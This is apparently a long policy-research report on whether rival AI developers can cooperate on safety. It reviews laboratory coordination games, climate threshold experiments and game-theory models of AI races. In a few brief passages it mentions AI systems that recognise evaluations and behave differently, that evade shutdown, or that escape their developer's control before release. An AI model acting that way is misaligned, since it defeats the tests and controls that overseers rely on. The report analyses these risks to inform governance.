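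Adding a weak outside enforcer may not help either. Ostrom describes an experiment in which Colombian villagers who depended on local forests decided how much time to spend harvesting wood. In five villages, people could talk. In five others, the experimenters limited harvesting to the best level for the group and fined violators, but the chance of an inspection was only 1 in 16 per round. The villagers with the rule harvested more than those who could talk. Other researchers have found that outside rules can crowd out voluntary cooperation. This is evidence against rules that people can easily evade, but only weak evidence about rules with reliable inspections.

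### Does it help to know that the others know?

All this concerns people who already share the facts. A separate group of experiments varies who knows what.

Thomas, DeScioli and colleagues (2014), in *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge*, had pairs of people play an assurance game for real money, with one as a butcher and the other as a baker. Each could work alone for a small but certain profit. They could earn more if the butcher made hot dogs and the baker made the buns, but only if both chose to do so and market conditions were good.

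The researchers varied how players learned that conditions were good. Some heard privately and didn't know whether their partner knew. Others knew that their partner knew, and a third group also knew that their partner knew that they knew. The last group heard the news over a loudspeaker, which made it common knowledge. In *Understanding common knowledge* (2015), Thomas told the Harvard Gazette that about 15 percent cooperated with private knowledge, 50 percent with shared knowledge and 85 percent with common knowledge. *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge*, the Association for Psychological Science's account of a talk by Steven Pinker, another of the researchers, gives about 10 percent, just under half and about 90 percent. Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative* reports a total of 1,033 people in four experiments.

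If two AI developers have payoffs like these and each has privately concluded that the danger justifies joint restraint, they therefore have good reason to say so publicly. The results also suggest that they could cooperate without common knowledge. About half of the laboratory subjects cooperated when they had only one or two levels of knowledge about each other, unlike the perfectly rational players in Rubinstein's electronic mail game.

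The experiment doesn't show how people act in a prisoner's dilemma, and the loudspeaker announced good news about cooperation. A public and accurate announcement that AI was safer than people had feared could reduce cooperation.

*You Better Play 7* (Devetag, Hosni and Sillari, 2012) reports evidence against giving common knowledge a special role. Players played 13 rounds of a version of van Huyck and colleagues' game in pairs, with a new partner each round. The researchers advised them to choose 7, the number that pays both players most if both choose it. One group saw the advice on their own screens, without knowing whether others saw it. A second group also sent it to their partners and were notified that their partners had read it. A third group heard the experimenter read it aloud.

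All three methods worked better than giving no advice, and sending the message led to successful coordination more often than the public reading. This may be because players sent a message every round, while the experimenter read the advice aloud only once, at the end of the practice rounds. Sending "choose 7" to a partner may also feel like promising to do so. In either case, rivals who repeatedly confirm their plans to each other might do better than rivals who attend one summit.

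People seem to use a shortcut when they think about common knowledge, since nobody can hold an endless chain of beliefs in mind. De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026), in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, asked people to judge what characters in short stories knew about each other. In one story, two neighbours see a car crash while standing together. For such stories, readers were on average 88 percent certain that the characters knew about the event, and still 73 percent certain of beliefs about beliefs six levels deep.

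The shortcut can also mislead people. In stories where one character had secretly learned what the other knew, 23 percent of the answers still endorsed beliefs of any depth. An AI developer that hears privately about a rival's fears could similarly overestimate how well the two understand each other. But the participants were judging stories and had nothing to lose by being wrong.

### Experiments about AI races

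In the 2026 study *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, players were more inclined to choose unsafe development when they were behind, much like the laggard in Roussel and colleagues' model. The study can show how position affects choices under simple rules, but not how often a real laggard would choose unsafe development, because that depends on how the prize and the danger compare outside the game.

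*Intelligence Rising* is a much richer role-playing game, in which teams act as governments and AI companies. Gruetzemacher, Avin, Fox and Saeri (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, drew on the experience of people who had run 43 games over four years. International agreements and challenges to them came up repeatedly. The researchers also emphasized that races are destabilizing, that cybersecurity is important, and that an unexpected crisis could change a game's course.

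A game like this can include theft, domestic politics and bargaining over several issues at once, which the laboratory experiments leave out. It can show ways an agreement might fail that nobody had thought to model. But no comparison group plays without talking, so the game can't measure how much talking helps. The outcomes also depend on the facilitators' assumptions about how AI will develop, and the facilitators themselves supplied the evidence about what happened.

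### From the laboratory to companies and states

The laboratory games leave out much that could make restraint harder. In the talk-only games, players learned the group's total after every round, so they could tell at once that someone had cheated, but not necessarily who. An AI developer might hide a large training run for months. The commons games also gave no player a way to win everything and end the game, so a player who kept an agreement could at worst lose some money to those who broke it.

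Leaders in an AI race may also differ from laboratory players, most of whom act for themselves. A chief executive answers to investors, and a president to voters and the military, so a personal promise may not bind the organisation. In a review of research on trust and cooperation, Balliet and Van Lange found that trust predicts cooperation less well between groups than between individuals. Someone who would readily give up the lead is also less likely to be running a leading company, and the more cooperative executives may already have left.

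It is unclear whether larger stakes would make cooperation more or less likely. They make cheating more tempting, but they also make the prospect of everyone racing more frightening, and laboratory players who defect don't risk dying with everyone else.

Other differences could make cooperation more likely outside the laboratory. Strangers who meet for two hours have no reputations to protect and cannot hire inspectors, sign contracts or ask a legislature for help. Companies can do all three, and states can at least negotiate inspections. Companies and states also have much more time to agree on a rule and fix it when it fails.

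Farmers in Nepal have built such arrangements with their livelihoods at stake. They met regularly, appointed monitors and penalized people who broke their rules. The irrigation systems they ran themselves generally produced more rice and shared water more fairly than government systems. Ostrom also describes a study of fishers on a Brazilian lake that supports using games as evidence about real behaviour. Fishers who contributed more in a public goods game also used nets with larger holes, which let young fish escape.

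But she warned that many groups with shared resources have struggled and failed. In the systems that lasted, users typically monitored one another and penalised rule-breakers lightly at first, then more heavily if they continued. AI developers could copy this while they remained roughly equal, but it would be much harder once one of them was close to a decisive advantage. A farmer who takes too much water will still need the neighbours' cooperation next season, whereas a developer that expects to dominate its rivals has much less reason to fear their penalties.

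## Which facts help when everyone learns them, and which make racing worse?

Rivals in an AI race could all learn how likely a catastrophe is, at what point in AI development the danger begins, and how far ahead each of them is. Learning that a catastrophe is likely generally encourages restraint. Learning where the danger begins can encourage much more restraint, but only if the rivals know the point quite precisely. Learning who is ahead can make them either more careful or less careful.

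Much of the evidence about shared knowledge of a danger comes from research on climate change, where countries must cut emissions together to avoid disaster.

### How likely is a catastrophe?

In 2008 the biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues had 30 groups of six students play a game about preventing dangerous climate change. Each student started with €40. In each of ten rounds, they chose to pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account, without talking to the others. If the group's payments reached €120, or €20 per student, everyone kept what they had left. If the group fell short, each student had a 10, 50 or 90 percent chance of losing all the money they had left, and the researchers told them which.

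| Chance of loss if the group falls short | Expected earnings if nobody pays | Earnings if everyone pays €20 | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | €36 | €20 | 0 of 10 |
| 50 percent | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 90 percent | €4 | €20 | 5 of 10 |

When the risk was 10 percent, the students had good reason to keep their money, so a group that had believed it was 90 percent would have been right to stop paying once it learned the true figure. When the risk was 90 percent, they could all earn five times as much by reaching the target, but half the groups failed. At that risk, everyone paying €20 is an equilibrium, but so is nobody paying, as in an assurance game.

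Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, attributed the failures mainly to the ban on communication, and argued that countries able to negotiate a treaty should find this game rather easy. Suppose six countries agree to pay €20 each and one pulls out. The other five would then do best to pay €84 between them. The sixth can pay the missing €36 or let the group fail, and either way it can expect to end up with €4. It would have kept €20 by staying in, so it has no reason to pull out.

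AI developers could not threaten a deserter in this way. Five of six countries can leave a gap that the sixth has to fill, because only the total matters. If one of six AI developers races, the other five can't make its system safer by being more careful with their own, and they gain nothing by being less careful.

### Where does the danger begin?

Milinski's students knew exactly how much they had to pay to be safe, and Barrett's theory explains why that matters. Cutting emissions is normally a prisoner's dilemma, since each country bears the full cost of its own cuts and gets only a small share of the benefit. But if countries know the threshold for catastrophe and have agreed to cut just enough to avoid crossing it, a country that does slightly less than its share brings the catastrophe on everyone, including itself. If the catastrophe is bad enough, each country will do its share as long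 as the others do theirs. This turns the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game, the family of games that includes the assurance game.

If nobody knows exactly where the threshold is, a country that does slightly less makes the catastrophe only slightly more likely. The country may well find the saving worth the added risk, so the prisoner's dilemma returns. Uncertainty about how much damage the catastrophe would do has no such effect in Barrett's model, because countries plan for the average damage.

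Uncertainty about the threshold for catastrophe can make countries much less willing to do their share. In one of Barrett's examples, 20 countries must make cuts totalling 600 units to avoid a catastrophe. The cuts are worthwhile for the group if the catastrophe would cost each country at least 50, and each country will willingly do its share if the catastrophe would cost it at least 421. If the countries know only that the threshold is between 590 and 610 and want to remove the danger completely, the first figure rises only to 55, but the second rises to 8,703.

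Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested the theory on 500 students in groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to ten cheap chips, at 10 cents each, and up to ten expensive ones, at €1 each. Each member received 5 cents for every chip the group contributed, but lost €15 if the group's total fell below a threshold. Before choosing, the students proposed a group target and pledged their own contributions, but neither was binding.

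Some groups knew that the threshold was 150 chips, while others knew only a range, centred on 150, in which every value was equally likely. In theory, cooperation fails if the range is more than 15.8 chips wide, because an extra expensive chip is then worth less to its buyer than it costs. Within the range, each expensive chip costs €1 and returns 5 cents, for a net cost of 95 cents. It also lowers the buyer's chance of losing €15. If the range is 10 chips wide, the chance falls by 10 percentage points, which is worth €1.50, but if the range is 20 chips wide, it falls by only 5 points, which is worth 75 cents.

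| Threshold | Average target proposed | Average number contributed | Students who gave at least what they pledged | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 152 | 151 | 98 percent | 8 of 10 |
| 145 to 155 | 158 | 154 | 80 percent | 4 of 10 for certain, and the rest with a chance of 30 to 80 percent |
| 140 to 160 | 161 | 117 | 55 percent | None |
| 135 to 165 | 163 | 113 | 46 percent | None |
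| 100 to 200 | 166 | 77 | 18 percent | One group had a 7 percent chance |

Cooperation mostly held when the range was 10 chips wide and collapsed when it was 20 chips wide. The most generous group in the 140 to 160 condition contributed 139 chips, one fewer than the minimum that could have saved it. As the uncertainty grew, students called for higher targets but gave less. If AI developers behave the same way, their public calls for a wide safety margin are poor evidence that they will keep to one.

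The conditions with a threshold of 150 and a threshold of 100 to 200 came from an experiment that Barrett and Dannenberg published in 2012. The experiment also found that uncertainty about the size of the loss did not undermine cooperation.

The dividing line equals the loss divided by the net cost of a chip, so it isn't a fixed percentage. Doubling the loss to €30 would double the line to almost 32 chips. If people see an AI catastrophe as vastly worse than losing a race, they might hold back even if they know only roughly where the danger begins. But a developer that expects to gain a great deal by going a little further would need a much more exact idea of where it begins before holding back.

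Knowledge of this kind may also come late. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025), groups of six played ten rounds of a game like Milinski's, with a threshold anywhere from $0 to $240. Halfway through, some groups learned that the threshold was within 10 percent of $120, and others that it was within 30 percent. The narrower warning improved cooperation and made catastrophe less likely, though not reliably, while the wider one didn't help.

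### Does AI have a threshold that anyone could know?

AI might become uncontrollable at a particular level of capability, for example when a system can improve itself without human help or evade attempts to shut it down. If everyone knew exactly where that level was, no developer would gain anything by crossing it, even if its rivals were about to. Developers wouldn't need to trust each other to stop there, though they might still race to reach it.

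Suppose instead that they know only roughly where the line is. A developer whose rivals have stopped gains 1.6 from each further step, and a catastrophe would cost it 20. These figures follow the earlier RAND examples, but the calculation is only an illustration. A step is worth taking if it has less than an 8 percent chance of crossing the line. If the line is equally likely to be at any of the next 12 steps, the first step is already too dangerous, so the developer stops. If it could be at any of the next 20, the first step carries only a 5 percent risk. The developer can take eight steps before the next one looks too dangerous, but those eight steps together carry a 40 percent risk of catastrophe.

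The line may also differ between developers. Better safety methods could let one developer go further than another, and a developer that trusts its methods may think the line for others doesn't apply to it.

Evaluations, which test what an AI system can do and how it behaves, could reduce some of the uncertainty. If a system breaks into a well-defended computer network during a test, rivals no longer have to argue about whether AI can do that. Repeating the test on each new model can also show how quickly such abilities are growing.

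It is harder to interpret a test in which a system doesn't show a dangerous ability. The system may lack the ability, the testers may not have found how to bring it out, or the system may have recognised the test and behaved differently. Evaluations are therefore better at showing that a danger has arrived than that it is still far away. They also measure abilities, so they can show that a system is able to escape control without showing whether it would try or whether safeguards would stop it. Nobody can safely run an experiment to find the point at which humanity would lose control.

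The danger may also rise gradually, without any threshold. *The level of climate-change mitigation depends on how humans assess the risk* (Hagel, Milinski and Marotzke, 2017) compares the original game, in which the risk stays at 90 percent until the group's payments reach €120, with versions in which the risk falls as the group pays more.

| How the risk of loss falls from 90 percent to zero | Groups that reached €120 | Average paid by a group | Average earnings per student |
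|---|---|---|---|
| All at once at €120 | 7 of 11 | €119.80 | €12.40 |
| Steadily between €80 and €120 | 1 of 11 | €111.60 | €17.40 |
| Steadily between €0 and €120 | 0 of 11 | €87.30 | €16.80 |

Groups paid more when there was a sharp line, but four of them narrowly missed it and lost everything. Groups that faced a gradual danger settled for a remaining risk of 19 or 24 percent on average and ended up with more money. Accepting that much risk is sensible when a few euros are at stake, but it would be appalling if everyone's lives were. If AI's dangers rise gradually, rivals with accurate beliefs might still accept such a risk.

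Developers could set their own limit, such as a rule against training anything more capable than a system that passes a certain test. Everyone would then know where to stop, but exceeding the limit would not automatically cause a disaster, so rivals would have to deter each other. Barrett thinks the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, succeeded partly because its trade restrictions turned a prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game. A limit on AI would need a comparable penalty, such as cutting off chip supplies to anyone who exceeded it.

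### How far ahead is each rival?

Knowing who is ahead can be harmful even when the information is accurate. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman showed this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), using a model of teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Askell and colleagues drew on the 2016 journal version of that report.

Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. It then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. The AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

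A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e is enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

If two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader can choose the highest safety level that gives the second team no reason to overtake it. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety level s. To overtake it, the second team has to choose a safety level below s − Δ, so its expected payoff is just under s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − e)s. Overtaking is therefore better for the second team only if s is greater than Δ/e, so the leader chooses a safety level of Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e exceeds 1.

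When enmity is 1, a leader that is 0.9 ahead takes a 10 percent risk of disaster, and one that is 0.3 ahead takes a 70 percent risk. Halving the enmity would let the second leader double its safety level, cutting the risk to 40 percent.

If the teams know only their own capabilities, weak teams take more risks than strong ones. With two teams, each sets its safety level at its capability divided by 1 + e. The risk is then high only if the winner is weak, which means both teams are weak. If teams don't know their own capabilities either, they all choose the same safety level.

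The table gives the chance of disaster with two teams, calculated from the paper's formulas. Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score, so a higher µ makes capability matter more relative to cutting corners.

| Enmity | µ | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50 percent | 78 percent | 67 percent |
| 1 | 1 | 50 percent | 67 percent | 67 percent |
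| 1 | 2 | 0 | 33 percent | 42 percent |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 8 percent | 23 percent |

In the last row, open information makes a disaster almost three times as likely as when each team knows only its own capability. Two strong teams that don't know each other's capability would both be careful, but if they learn that they are almost equally capable, each has to take more risks to keep from losing. In the top row, open information helps, because a team that has little enmity toward its rival and learns it is behind may prefer to let the leader win safely.

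More competitors make open information more dangerous. With five teams instead of two, the 42 percent in the third row rises to 67 percent.

Complete ignorance is the safest case in every row of the table, but nobody can choose it. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers in 2013 were close to it, because those researchers knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. Developers that have sold AI systems for years know much more about their own abilities.

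### When a small lead does not decide the race

In that model, the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. If a state's score is d higher than its rival's, its chance of winning is

1 / (1 + exp(−md)),

where m is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.1 gives a 55 percent chance of winning when m is 2 and an 88 percent chance when m is 20. As m grows without limit, any lead at all brings certain victory, which is the case that Armstrong and colleagues studied.

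Adding luck can reverse the result. In one example, with enmity at 0.9 and µ at 1.44, open information is more dangerous than private information when m is above about 6, and safer when m is below that.

Open information has two opposing effects. States that learn they are far apart in capability compete less, while states that learn they are close cut corners on safety to get ahead. How much harm this does depends on how far cutting corners improves a state's chances of winning. If luck plays a large part, it hardly helps, so even states that know they are close have little reason to do it. Under secrecy, a weak state may keep taking risks because it doesn't know whether its rival is weak too. The two papers therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest, and in both, states would be safest if they didn't know even their own capabilities.

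Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider a version of their model in which the loser's work can cause a disaster. This makes the race more dangerous, because each state gets less of the benefit of its own precautions and so takes fewer. AI would fit this version if an experiment at the second-place company could go as badly wrong as one at the leader.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with historical cases, some of which fit it better than others. The launch of the first satellite in 1957 made it public that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead, and the United States hurried its own programme. In the missile race, Soviet capabilities were secret, and the US Air Force wrongly believed that it was far behind. They suggest that credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented a dangerous build-up. But by their own account, the United States learned in 1961 that it had 40 missiles to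 the Soviet Union's four, and it still built more than 1,000 by 1965.

A wide gap may not calm bitter rivals, either. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of when states deploy risky technologies, finds that a moderately hostile laggard holds off on deploying unless it catches up with the leader. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise this work as showing that a wider gap lowers the risk when enmity is low and raises it when enmity is high. Telling a bitter rival that it is far behind could persuade it to deploy something unsafe while it still has a chance.

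Open information about capabilities should reduce the danger as long as AI progresses in many small steps. If AI later speeds up its own development, so that a few months' lead could settle the race, the same openness could make rivals reckless. A developer that wrongly thinks a small lead is decisive will also cut corners to get one, which is why Emery-Xu and colleagues warn against unfounded hype about rapid progress.

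### What should rivals tell one another?

People who call for AI developers to share information often mean several kinds at once. The case is strongest for sharing evidence about how dangerous AI is, at least when that evidence is alarming. Reassuring evidence could weaken restraint, as it would have among the students in Milinski's experiment, but people would soon stop believing a developer that published only alarming results.

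Sharing test results could also help rivals work out where the danger begins. Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment suggests that the benefit may come unevenly. Narrowing the range where the danger might begin from 100 chips to 20 saved no groups, but narrowing it from 20 to 10 saved several. Better measurement could therefore still help even if early improvements don't.

Evidence that an AI system is dangerous is often also evidence that it is capable. A developer that announces that its new model can carry out AI research by itself warns its rivals but also shows them how far ahead it is. In a decisive race between bitter rivals, revealing that lead could do more harm than the warning does good. An independent body might be able to give the warning without revealing who is ahead, by collecting test results from every developer and reporting only that some system had reached an agreed level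 of danger. Rivals would still guess whose system it was, and the report's accuracy would depend on the body's access to systems that developers use internally and never release.

Keeping quiet about capabilities may not hide them for long. If revealing a large lead can discourage rivals, they may take a developer's silence as a sign that the race is close. Emery-Xu and colleagues leave this out because states in their model do not choose what to disclose.

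A leader can also share technical knowledge with a laggard that agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, an exchange described in *The IAEA Solution*. The leader gives the laggard other discoveries, and the pact can sometimes hold without outside enforcement because each side would lose something by breaking it. But when being first is very valuable, the pact can prevent a race only if the gap between the two is of certain sizes, so the rivals would need to know roughly how far apart they are to tell whether to try it.

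## Can rivals who watch each other keep to a safe pace?

AI developers release new models every few months and see much of what their rivals release, so if one speeds up, the others can respond. The prospect of that response may be enough to hold a developer back. A game played only once lacks this deterrent because a cheater never has to deal with the other player again.

### The threat of a return to racing

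Suppose A and B repeatedly play the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, with no known last round. Each follows a grim trigger strategy, holding back until either player races and then racing forever after. A player who races first gets 4 instead of 3 in that round, then 2 instead of 3 in every later round.

Let δ be how much a player values a payoff in the next round relative to the same payoff now. Keeping to the rule is worth 3/(1 − δ) and cheating is worth 4 + 2δ/(1 − δ), so keeping to the rule is better when δ is above one half. Patience raises δ. Anything that might end the game early lowers it, because a player who may not be around for the next round has less to lose from punishment.

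Slow detection also weakens the threat. If cheating goes unnoticed for k rounds, the cheater gets 4 in each, and restraint is the better choice only if δᵏ is above one half. With δ at 0.9, the threat still works if the rival takes six rounds to notice, but not seven.

Game theorists call the general result the folk theorem, because they all knew it in the 1950s before anyone had published it. In *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) proved a version for players who value the future less than the present. If these players are patient enough, repeated play can support almost any outcome that gives each player more than the minimum the others could force on it.

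The threat also has to be credible. Sorin (2023) explains that later versions of the theorem require the punishment to be an equilibrium itself, so that players would carry it out. This requirement is easy to meet in a prisoner's dilemma, where joint racing is already an equilibrium. It is harder to meet if a joint race is so dangerous that the victim of cheating would rather stay behind than retaliate.

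The theorem does not predict restraint either. An infinitely repeated game has many equilibrium outcomes (Rasmusen 1992), and racing in every round is one of them.

### Two firms and a moving safety line

The economists Fudenberg and Koh apply these ideas to AI in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. Two firms each choose a development speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing), and can change it at any time. Safety, meaning the level of capability that people know how to handle, advances at a fixed speed v (g in the paper) between 0 and 1. Both firms see everything immediately.

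If x is a firm's own capability and y is its rival's, the firm earns profit at the rate

exp(αx − βy), with α greater than β.

A developer's profit rises at rate α with its own progress and falls at rate β with its rival's. When both advance together, each developer's profit grows at rate α − β.

The danger depends on z, the distance between the more capable firm and the safety line. The hazard, which is the rate at which disaster strikes, is

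λ(z) = 0 if z is zero or less, and λ₀ + φ(z) if z is above zero.

There is no risk on or below the line. Above it, the hazard starts at λ₀ and may rise with distance from the line, but never at an increasing rate. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, which is the only loss the firms care about.

Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of a race in one number, the effective hazard. Let R be what a firm can expect if both race forever from the safety line, measured in years of its current profit, and let r be the rate at which it discounts the future. The effective hazard is then

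λₑ = 1/R − (r − α + β).

This is the constant hazard that would make racing worth exactly R. It determines which of three situations the firms are in:

| Effective hazard | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − v)(α − β) | Only racing |
| Between the two cutoffs | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − v)α | Only pacing |

Pacing means that both firms advance along the safety line at speed v, with no risk. The lower cutoff is the profit growth they give up by pacing together instead of racing together. If the hazard is below this cutoff, both firms prefer the joint race, so they have no collective action problem with each other, even if everyone else wants them to slow down. Between the cutoffs, they are in something like an assurance game. There is no prisoner's dilemma, because each firm would see the other cheat at once and respond before the cheater gained anything.

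### A worked example

Suppose the hazard is the same at any distance above the line and therefore equals the effective hazard. Let α be 0.4, β 0.2, r 0.3 and v 0.5, with time in years. These numbers are illustrative and don't come from the paper. A year of racing then raises a firm's own profit by about 49 percent and lowers its rival's by about 18 percent. The cutoffs are 0.1 and 0.2 a year.

If both rivals keep to the safe pace, the outcome is worth 1/(r − v(α − β)), or 5 years of current profit. If both race, it is worth 1/(r − α + β + λ).

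| Hazard per year | Chance of disaster in one year of racing | Both pace | Both race | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5 percent | 5 | 6.7 | Racing |
| 0.15 | 14 percent | 5 | 4 | Racing or pacing |
| 0.25 | 22 percent | 5 | 2.9 | Pacing |

In the top row, the firms race although they know that a disaster is 39 percent likely within ten years. They do so because their profits are growing fast enough to make up for that risk, and because they do not count anybody else's losses. Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms would find pacing easier to sustain if they counted some of those losses.

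The table is for firms that start on the safety line. Firms already above it have to pause until safety catches up, and the danger continues during the pause. At a hazard of 0.15, a pause is worthwhile only if it would last less than about a year. At 0.25, the limit is about two years. If the pause would have to be longer, even firms that would have kept to a safe pace had they started on the line would race forever, so rivals who agree about the danger too late may not act on it.

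### What a leader gains by slowing down

In the RAND model, when two firms are equally advanced and one is certain to race, the other's best reply is to race too, because its rival would push the frontier forward at full speed anyway.

When one firm is strictly ahead, the danger depends only on that firm's capability. If the leader slows to speed v on the safety line, the hazard is zero until the follower catches up. Slowing reduces the leader's profit growth by (1 − v)α. The follower races whether or not the leader slows, so the follower's effect on the leader's profit doesn't change. The leader therefore gains from slowing whenever the hazard from racing is above (1 − v)α, which is the upper cutoff.

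In the example, suppose the leader is ahead by as much capability as half a year of racing would add. If the leader paces while the follower races, the follower closes the gap at half racing speed and draws level in a year. At a hazard of 0.25, the leader's payoff is 2.86 if it races throughout and 2.98 if it paces for that year and then races, so it benefits from pacing even though the follower never slows down. At a hazard of 0.15, pacing for that year would lower the leader's payoff from 4 to 3.83.

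This also matters when firms are level. If one drops back a little, the other becomes the leader and has its own reason to slow down. A firm that promised to race whatever happened would therefore be promising to act against its own interest. Fudenberg and Koh rule out such promises by requiring each firm's strategy to be its best choice in every situation, including those that never arise.

Their result for high hazards depends on this requirement. In a version of the model with delayed information, they show that however high the hazard, it is still an equilibrium, in the weaker sense used earlier in this report, for two firms that are level to race forever. Each expects the other to race no matter what, and neither ever drops back to test that expectation. A very high hazard therefore stops the race only if each firm expects its rival to respond sensibly to being ahead.

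### Faster safety and more patience

Faster safety progress favours pacing because it reduces the growth that firms give up. If v were 0.8 instead of 0.5 in the example, the cutoffs would fall from 0.1 and 0.2 to 0.04 and 0.08. A hazard of 0.05 would then be enough to make pacing possible, and a hazard of 0.15 would rule out racing.

But racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as a racing firm, when the hazard starts at zero and rises steadily with distance from the line. The firms then move away from the line so slowly that the danger takes a long time to build up.

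Patience also favours pacing, but for a different reason than in the folk theorem. A patient firm gives more weight to the later years of a race, when the frontier is further above the line and the hazard is higher. If the hazard is constant, as in the example, the cutoffs don't depend on patience.

In this model, the threat to race forever if the other firm races (a grim trigger) can sustain permanent pacing, provided that the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff and both firms prefer permanent pacing to permanent racing. But threats can also sustain worse arrangements. If profits grow fast enough, the firms can take turns racing in equilibrium, at some risk of disaster, and both expect to earn more than they would by pacing safely. AI companies could therefore reach an understanding that the public wouldn't want.

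### Models that nobody outside can see

AI companies often have stronger models in-house than the ones they sell. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a lag, L, between developing a capability and deploying it. Until it is deployed, a new capability is invisible to the rival and produces neither profit nor risk. A firm that secretly starts racing builds up a lead of (1 − v)L before its rival can respond, and keeps that lead even if the rival then races too.

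At hazards between the cutoffs, pacing is an equilibrium only if the lag is short enough. In the example, the longest lag at which pacing can hold is about three years at a hazard of 0.15, but only about six months at 0.11. Above the upper cutoff, pacing can hold at any lag, because a secret race is too dangerous to be worth the lead. Below the lower cutoff, pacing fails no matter how short the lag is.

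Firms can therefore benefit from revealing their internal progress, as long as they can commit to doing so. Fudenberg and Koh suggest letting in an outside evaluator such as METR, an organisation that assesses the risks of advanced AI. Their analysis probably understates the problem, since a hidden AI model could escape its developer's control before anyone sold access to it. If the hidden model sped up its developer's research, the secret lead would also be larger than (1 − v)L.

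### When stopping is permanent

Firms that keep to a safe pace can always speed up again. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead considers two firms that race at full speed until they stop for good. In this model, danger comes only from pushing the frontier further, so it ends once both firms have stopped.

If two rival firms can each see immediately when the other stops, neither will push capabilities past a certain level in any equilibrium. At that level, further progress is no longer worth the risk to a firm whose rival has already stopped. A firm that stops there can count on its rival to see this and stop too, so neither has a reason to go further.

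Slow detection can remove the ceiling, because a firm that stops falls behind until its rival notices. In one of the paper's examples, if we take the unit of time to be a year, racing past the ceiling brings disaster after one year on average. Racing forever is an equilibrium only if a rival takes more than 15 years on average to notice a stop. The threshold is this high because a safe future is worth 10 years of profit and an endless race only about 1.2, so even a small chance that the rival will notice before disaster strikes makes stopping worthwhile.

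Doubts about whether a rival will ever stop do more damage. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that each firm might be a "crazy" type that never stops. If trust is low enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With more trust, firms may either stop together immediately or race forever. With still more trust, a firm benefits from stopping first and relying on the other to follow, and two sane firms are then unlikely to race forever.

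Better monitoring can make things worse at intermediate levels of trust. In the same example, suppose each firm thinks its rival is only about 8 percent likely to be sane. The danger is so great that both may still stop at once, as long as news of a stop takes more than about 2.3 years on average to arrive. If news arrives faster, each firm prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped, so neither stops. Going first becomes the better choice only when the average delay is below about seven months. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore keep both firms from stopping, even though a larger improvement would lead them to stop.

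The paper ends with a case in which knowing more about the danger can prolong a race. If existing systems stay dangerous after development stops, stopping removes only the additional risk from going further, so firms respond to how fast the risk is growing rather than how high it already is. A higher level of unavoidable risk even makes them race longer, because they have less of a future to protect. Warnings about existing systems could therefore prolong a race unless people also expect safety work to make those systems safer.

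### Firms that copy what pays

Companies may not calculate this carefully. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models developers that tend to copy whichever strategy has earned others the most. An unsafe developer works s times as fast as a safe one, but has a probability p of a setback in which it loses everything. Some developers are always safe, some are never safe, and some start out safe and then copy their rival's last move.

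In a short race, the final prize matters far more than the income along the way. If everyone is unsafe, they share the prize s times as quickly, but each has a probability p of losing its share. All are better off being safe if p is above 1 − 1/s.

Safety needs a higher risk than that to spread by copying. A safe developer wins half the prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer wins the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one, three times as much in total before speed and setbacks come in. Safe behaviour therefore tends to spread only if p is above 1 − 1/(3s). When unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, this gives three zones:

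| Chance of a setback | What spreads | What pays best on average |
|---|---|---|
| Above 78 percent | Safety | Safety |
| 33 to 78 percent | Risk-taking | Safety |
| Below 33 percent | Risk-taking | Risk-taking |

Retaliation doesn't move these boundaries, because a developer that starts safe and then copies an unsafe rival is already too far behind to catch up before the prize is gone. With more developers, the middle zone grows and the top zone disappears, because at least one developer is more likely to skip safety precautions and win.

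In the bottom zone, rules that forced every developer to be safe would lower the average payoff. In a long race, where regular income matters more than the final prize, developers can even be too cautious, and Han and colleagues suggest encouraging them to take more risks. This is a fair warning against treating every fast-moving field as a dangerous race. But they measure social welfare by the developers' average payoff, which leaves out harm to everyone else. Copying also depends on seeing what happened to others, which is impossible after a disaster that leaves no survivors.

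### More rivals, an uncertain hazard and a decisive prize

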